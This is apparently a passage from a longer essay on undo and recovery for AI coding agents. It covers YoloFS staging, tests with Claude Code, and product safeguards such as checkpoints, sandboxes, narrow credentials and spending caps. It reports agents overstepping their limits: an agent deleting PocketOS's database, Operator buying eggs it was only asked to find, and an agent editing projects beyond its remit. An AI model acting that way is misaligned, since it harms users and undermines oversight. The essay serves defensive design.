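*Reflections on Undo* distinguishes undo as a system function from undo as the user's intention to get back to an earlier situation by whatever means will work. The function may not restore the situation the user wants when more than one person, or a person and an agent, have been changing the same thing.

In *Moving Between Contexts*, Dix gives the example of Alison and Brian, who are editing a document together. Alison makes a change, Brian makes another, and then Alison presses undo. A global undo reverses Brian's change because it is the latest. A local undo reverses Alison's change, as she would expect, but the system has to remove an earlier step while keeping a later one.

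It can do this safely if the two changes commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order. If *a* is Alison's change, *b* is Brian's and *s* is the original document, the condition is:

*a*(*b*(*s*)) = *b*(*a*(*s*))

The system can then treat Alison's change as if it had come last, and reverse it alone. Changes to separate objects, such as two shapes in a drawing, usually commute. Changes to text often don't, because an insertion moves everything after it. In Dix's example, Alison inserts "beautiful" after the 24th character of a sentence, to describe Brian, and Brian inserts "adorable" after the 10th, to describe Alison. If the system simply swaps the order, "beautiful" lands inside Brian's name and produces "Bbeautifulrian". To get the right sentence, the system has to move Alison's insertion eight characters later, the length of "adorable".

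Some conflicts can't be repaired this way. Suppose one change renumbers employee 235 as 573, and the next raises the salary of employee 573. Anyone undoing only the first change must decide who should keep the raise. Prakash and Knister, in *A framework for undoing actions in collaborative systems*, let people reverse their own changes but accepted that conflicts with other people's changes may prevent it. Dix reports that formal analysis confirmed that some nasty cases will always remain. He suggests that designers concentrate on helping users put things right themselves.

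A supervisor and an agent can easily have the same problem. If a researcher adds a paragraph to paper.final while the agent is reformatting it, restoring yesterday's copy removes the new paragraph along with the formatting. Jer Crane lost much more this way at PocketOS, where the first copy he restored lacked three months of bookings.

### YoloFS, step by step

YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues' file system, avoids many of these conflicts by staging the agent's changes, which means holding them apart from the real files until a person accepts them. The name comes from "YOLO mode", a nickname for auto-approval. YoloFS runs inside the Linux kernel, which is where file undo belonged according to ROBT, and works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI.

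Suppose the researcher with the old drafts had been using it:

1. **The agent runs `rm paper*`.** YoloFS marks the four files as deleted and hides them from the agent, but the real files stay on the disk. If the agent edits a file, it edits a copy.
2. **YoloFS takes a snapshot.** It does this after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. **The agent can go back.** If it notices paper.final in the list, it can return to the snapshot before the deletion. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version too, so the agent can reverse a mistaken return.
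4. **Sensitive files need permission.** The user can allow or deny all access to a file or folder, make it read-only, or require a prompt before any access or only before changes. The agent has to wait for an answer, and if none comes, YoloFS refuses the access.
5. **The researcher reviews the result.** YoloFS lists the overall changes and any accesses it blocked. The researcher can commit the changes to the real files, discard them or leave them staged for later. The agent cannot commit its own changes or alter its own permissions.

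Unlike ordinary permission prompts, which name a command, the prompts in step 4 name a file. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a routine command for compiling a program, run on a project that relies on malicious outside software. While the program compiles, that software tries to read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. An ordinary prompt would show only the build command. YoloFS lets the build start without a prompt, then pauses the attempt to read the key and asks the user whether to allow it.

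Staging does not remove every conflict. If the researcher edits the real paper.final while the agent's version is still staged, somebody has to combine the two. Zhong and colleagues leave such merging to other systems.

### Eleven tasks with hidden damage

To test YoloFS, the researchers gave Claude Code 11 projects of 10 to 41 lines each and asked it to run a routine command in each one. Every command also did damage that its name did not suggest. In some projects, the agent could have found the cause by reading a short script. In others, the cause was behind several layers of files or in a compiled program with no source code. The researchers did not tell the agent to look for damage.

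Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage only once, when it took a compiled program apart and then consulted the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one, it ran a linter, a tool that checks code for errors, and saw that two files had disappeared. It judged this unusual for a linter and went back to the earlier snapshot. The linter was a compiled program, and the agent did better because it could see the command's effects without having to understand the command beforehand.

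In the other three tasks the agent saw the changes and accepted them:

- A deployment script copied the source code into another folder and then deleted the original. Claude Code noticed the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment.
- An installation script replaced two configuration files with standard settings. The agent judged the new contents safe and expected.
- A program for repairing configuration files reset two of them. The agent read both and took the changes for the repairs it had asked for.

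In Norman's terms these were mistakes, and they support Rizzo and colleagues' objection. The agent's expectation was wrong, so it found no discrepancy when it compared the result with what it expected. Better feedback would have helped only if it had also supplied the missing fact, such as that the deleted folder was the one the user wanted to keep.

Zhong and colleagues rightly describe these three cases as correctable by the user, since all the changes were still staged. But no user took part in the test, so it doesn't show how many people would have rejected the changes. Most people would probably question the deletion of a source folder, but a line saying that a configuration file has changed is much easier to accept without thinking. The projects were also so small that the agent had only a few changes to read, whereas real work might produce thousands.

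A second test used 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it interrupted the user less than half as often:

| Location of the files | Interruptions per task, Claude Code alone | With YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the project | 0.8 | 0 |
| Outside the project | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Reached through a link | 1.0 | 0.8 |
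| All tasks | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Most of the reduction in interruptions came from work inside the project, where YoloFS lets the agent go ahead because the user can still reject the changes. Codex interrupted just as rarely, at 0.4 times per task, and completed every task. A program answered all the prompts, choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" whenever it could. The test therefore measured how often people would be interrupted, but not whether they would make better decisions.

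YoloFS is also limited to protecting files. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database by sending a request to another company's server, and a file system cannot hold back such a request. YoloFS might have stopped the agent from reading the token it used, but only if the token was stored outside the project or the user had restricted the file containing it, because by default YoloFS doesn't ask about files inside the project.

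### Protections in current products

YoloFS is a research system, though its code is public. Commercial products offer several narrower protections, and each leaves something out:

| Protection | Example | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Claude Code can rewind an agent's edits | Databases, remote services and changes made by shell commands |
| Version control | Git can restore earlier versions of a project | Files it does not track, and damage to its own records |
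| Delayed deletion | Railway keeps a deleted storage volume for 48 hours | Data deleted inside a volume, and losses noticed too late |
| Separate databases | Replit separates development data from live data | An agent that obtains access to the live data anyway |
| Narrow credentials | Railway offers tokens for a single project or environment | Harm within that project or environment |
| Sandboxes | Codex limits which files a command can reach | Files inside the limits, and commands the user lets out |

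When Anthropic announced checkpoints for Claude Code in September 2025, it said that they covered the agent's edits but not shell commands, and advised people to use version control as well. Checkpoints therefore don't cover files deleted with the shell command `rm`. Norman's directory had the opposite weakness, since it caught deletions but missed overwritten files. The gap in checkpoints matters most in accept-edits mode, where the agent can run `rm` inside the project without asking. Someone who has seen the rewind command restore an edited file may reasonably expect it to restore a deleted one, approve or ignore deletions on that basis, and lose files as a result.

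Git can recover some deleted files, but Zhong and colleagues note that users often set it to ignore large or sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. The developer with the Windows junctions lost both the files and their history.

Delayed deletion would have helped Crane, because he knew about the loss at once. A customer who left the office on Friday afternoon and came back on Monday morning would have missed the 48-hour deadline. The delay also wouldn't help if an agent deleted the records inside a database but not the storage volume.

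Separating test data from live data protects the live data only if the agent has no credentials for it, as PocketOS found.

Narrow credentials limit the damage even when the agent misunderstands its task. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that he had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Access to only that project would have prevented this. But a user who must choose between kinds of access has to know what each one permits, which Crane did not. The safest design grants the narrowest useful access by default and makes people ask for more, so someone who misunderstands the options is more likely to block the agent than to expose the database.

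Sandboxes can restrict agents less than the name suggests. In March 2026, Codex and Cursor had them on by default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot required the user to turn them on, and OpenCode had none. When the Codex sandbox blocks a command, the harness shows a prompt offering to run it again outside the sandbox. This happened in all 11 of the tasks with hidden damage, and the prompt showed the command but not its effects. The protection then depended on the user's answer, so it had the same weaknesses as any other permission prompt.

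### Why undo depends on feedback

An invented example shows how much work undo can save. Suppose three harmful changes get past review, and each causes 10 hours of extra work if it can't be reversed. Without undo, the total is 30 hours. If the supervisor can reverse 80% of such changes in one hour each, then on average 2.4 of the three take one hour each and the other 0.6 take 10 hours each, for a total of 8.4 hours.

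That total assumes the supervisor notices every reversible change while it can still be reversed. If they notice only half in time, they reverse 1.2 changes and lose the work from the other 1.8, which raises the total to 19.2 hours.

If *r* is the share of changes that can be reversed and *n* is the share of those that the supervisor notices in time, the average cost of a change in hours is:

10 − 9*rn*

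Because *r* and *n* are multiplied, a high value of one cannot make up for a low value of the other. A company that made every change reversible would reduce the 19.2 hours to 16.5. If it instead helped the supervisor notice every reversible change, the total would fall to 8.4 hours.

Companies can raise *n* by showing people the effects of each command, so that they notice mistakes sooner, or by keeping old data for longer, so that mistakes noticed late can still be undone. The second is often easier, since storage is much cheaper than it was when ROBT worried about full disks. Rizzo and colleagues also recommended logging actions that leave no clear trace. In a system for planning production at a steel mill, they recorded each command with its time and saved a picture of the screen whenever the operator changed views. A supervisor who discovers a loss a week later needs a similar record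 to work out which snapshot to restore.

### Messages, payments and secrets

Restoring a snapshot cannot undo some effects. In *Human-Computer Interaction*, Dix, Finlay and colleagues distinguish backward recovery, which returns to an earlier state, from forward recovery, which accepts the present state and works towards the desired one. Forward recovery may be the only option when what has happened can't be undone. They give the example of a person who sneezes while building a house of cards.

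A mail program cannot recall a message from someone else's inbox, but it can delay sending it. Gmail's "undo send" does this, giving the user up to 30 seconds to cancel. That is long enough for someone who notices a wrong address right after pressing send, but little use to a supervisor who leaves an agent to work alone and checks on it later.

A better design would stage email by holding the agent's messages in an outbox until the supervisor releases them, because once a message is sent, the supervisor can only follow it with a correction or an apology. The agent can't continue with anything that depends on a reply, but the harness could reduce the waiting by sending routine replies to existing contacts after a short delay and holding messages to new recipients or long lists for approval. It should also make clear to the agent that a held message hasn't been sent. Otherwise the agent might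 carry on as if the recipient had read it, much as Gemini CLI carried on as if it had created a folder.

**Payments.** A spending cap limits a loss without requiring anyone to understand the purchase. The eggs that Operator bought for Geoffrey Fowler cost $31.43 with delivery and tip, so a $25 cap would have stopped the order, but a $50 cap would not. Since he had only asked the agent to find eggs, the right cap was zero. Total spending should also be limited, because an agent capped at $40 per purchase can still spend $1,200 in 30 purchases. Ideally the bank or card company would enforce both limits, since an agent's own safeguards can fail, as Operator's did.

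Refunds are an unreliable form of forward recovery. The seller decides whether to give one, and it may not include delivery charges. A shop is also unlikely to take back a dozen eggs. Supervisors should treat a possible refund as a way to reduce a loss, not as a reason to count a purchase as reversible.

**Secrets.** The owner of a stolen password, token or key can replace it so that the stolen copy stops working. This works particularly well for tokens and keys that expire quickly. Changing passwords doesn't make leaked medical records or private letters any less revealing, so the harness has to block access to such information before the agent reads it, as YoloFS does with files the user has marked as sensitive.

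Users have to approve the remaining actions in advance, but the evidence on permission prompts gives little reason to rely on approval alone. A cap would at least limit the cost of approvals like those for the lounge pass in Yan's experiment. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether and how the user can reverse an action, with stronger warnings when they can't. If the harness also stopped prompting for actions that are easy to undo, prompts would be rarer and more meaningful.

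In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) offer a similar rule for deciding what agents may do at all. They would give an agent more scope only where evidence shows that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely. In the research they reviewed, up to August 2026, the evidence that agents could act in more places was better than the evidence that anyone could recover when agents acted wrongly. In everyday use, the rule would let an agent draft messages well before it may send them, and fill a shopping basket well before it may pay.

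### Whether undo makes people careless

Undo might encourage people to take more risks. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) made this argument about Microsoft Word in *Alas I am Undone*. In version 5.1, undo almost always worked, but it stopped working if the user switched to or from the outline view. A person who accidentally deleted text and then switched to that view could not recover the text. Dix and colleagues argued that people who are used to a dependable undo behave less carefully, so they make errors they would never have made without it and lose work when it fails.

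They reported no experiment, but some people who supervise agents describe similar behaviour. Three of the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave permission requests less attention when the agent was in a sandbox or another controlled environment. That may be sensible if the sandbox contains nothing valuable.

Undo is also meant to encourage people to take risks. Ben Shneiderman's *Eight Golden Rules*, in a passage quoted by Goetz, recommends reversible actions because they relieve anxiety and encourage people to explore unfamiliar options. *Dealing with Undo* goes further and presents undo as a way to cope with a system whose behaviour the user cannot fully predict. This suits agents well, because a person who can reverse an agent's actions needs a less accurate mental model of the agent, though they still need an accurate model of how undo works.

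The invented example shows roughly how much carelessness would cancel the benefit of undo. If the supervisor notices every reversible change, they lose an average of 2.8 hours per harmful change, so they could let through 10 instead of three and still lose less than the original 30 hours. If they notice only half, they lose an average of 6.4 hours per harmful change, and letting through five would lose them 32 hours. A careless supervisor with undo and poor feedback can therefore lose more time than a careful one without undo.

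Designers can reduce this danger by making undo cover everything or, where that is impossible, by showing what it does not cover. For example, a harness could warn the user before it runs any shell command that its rewind function will not reverse.

Designers also need to make sure that undo is safe to use. Word 6 fixed the problem with the outline view and let people undo up to 100 steps. But Dix and colleagues imagined a user who accidentally undoes everything, then brushes the space bar while reaching for the redo button. Word treats the space as a new edit and discards the redo list, so up to 100 commands are lost. YoloFS avoids this problem by keeping the versions an agent abandons. Committing is still risky, because staged deletions then become real. A cautious designer could keep the replaced files for another week, as Norman kept his until he logged off.

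### Review at the end

Staging moves the user's decision from before each command to the end of the task, and people can approve a long list of changes as thoughtlessly as they approve a prompt. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that when he has three hours to deliver something, he reads nothing, tests the result and ships it if it works. Of the people they surveyed, 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished, but the programming experiment with silent defects showed how much such checks can miss.

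A final review still has some advantages over a prompt. The reviewer sees what has changed instead of a command that might change it, and doesn't have to answer immediately. They can also try the staged version, which may expose a missing file faster than reading a list would. The harness can help by listing deletions and overwritten files first, grouped by folder, and new files last, since an unwanted new file seldom does much harm.

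Leaving all review to the end also means that the agent may have built hours of work on an early error. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, partly for this reason. Restoring a snapshot returns the supervisor to the point just before the error, but discards the good work that came after it. Removing only the error works if the later changes still make sense without it, and Alison ran into this problem when she pressed undo. On a long task, reviewing the staged changes at each natural break, before the agent starts building on them, is safer.
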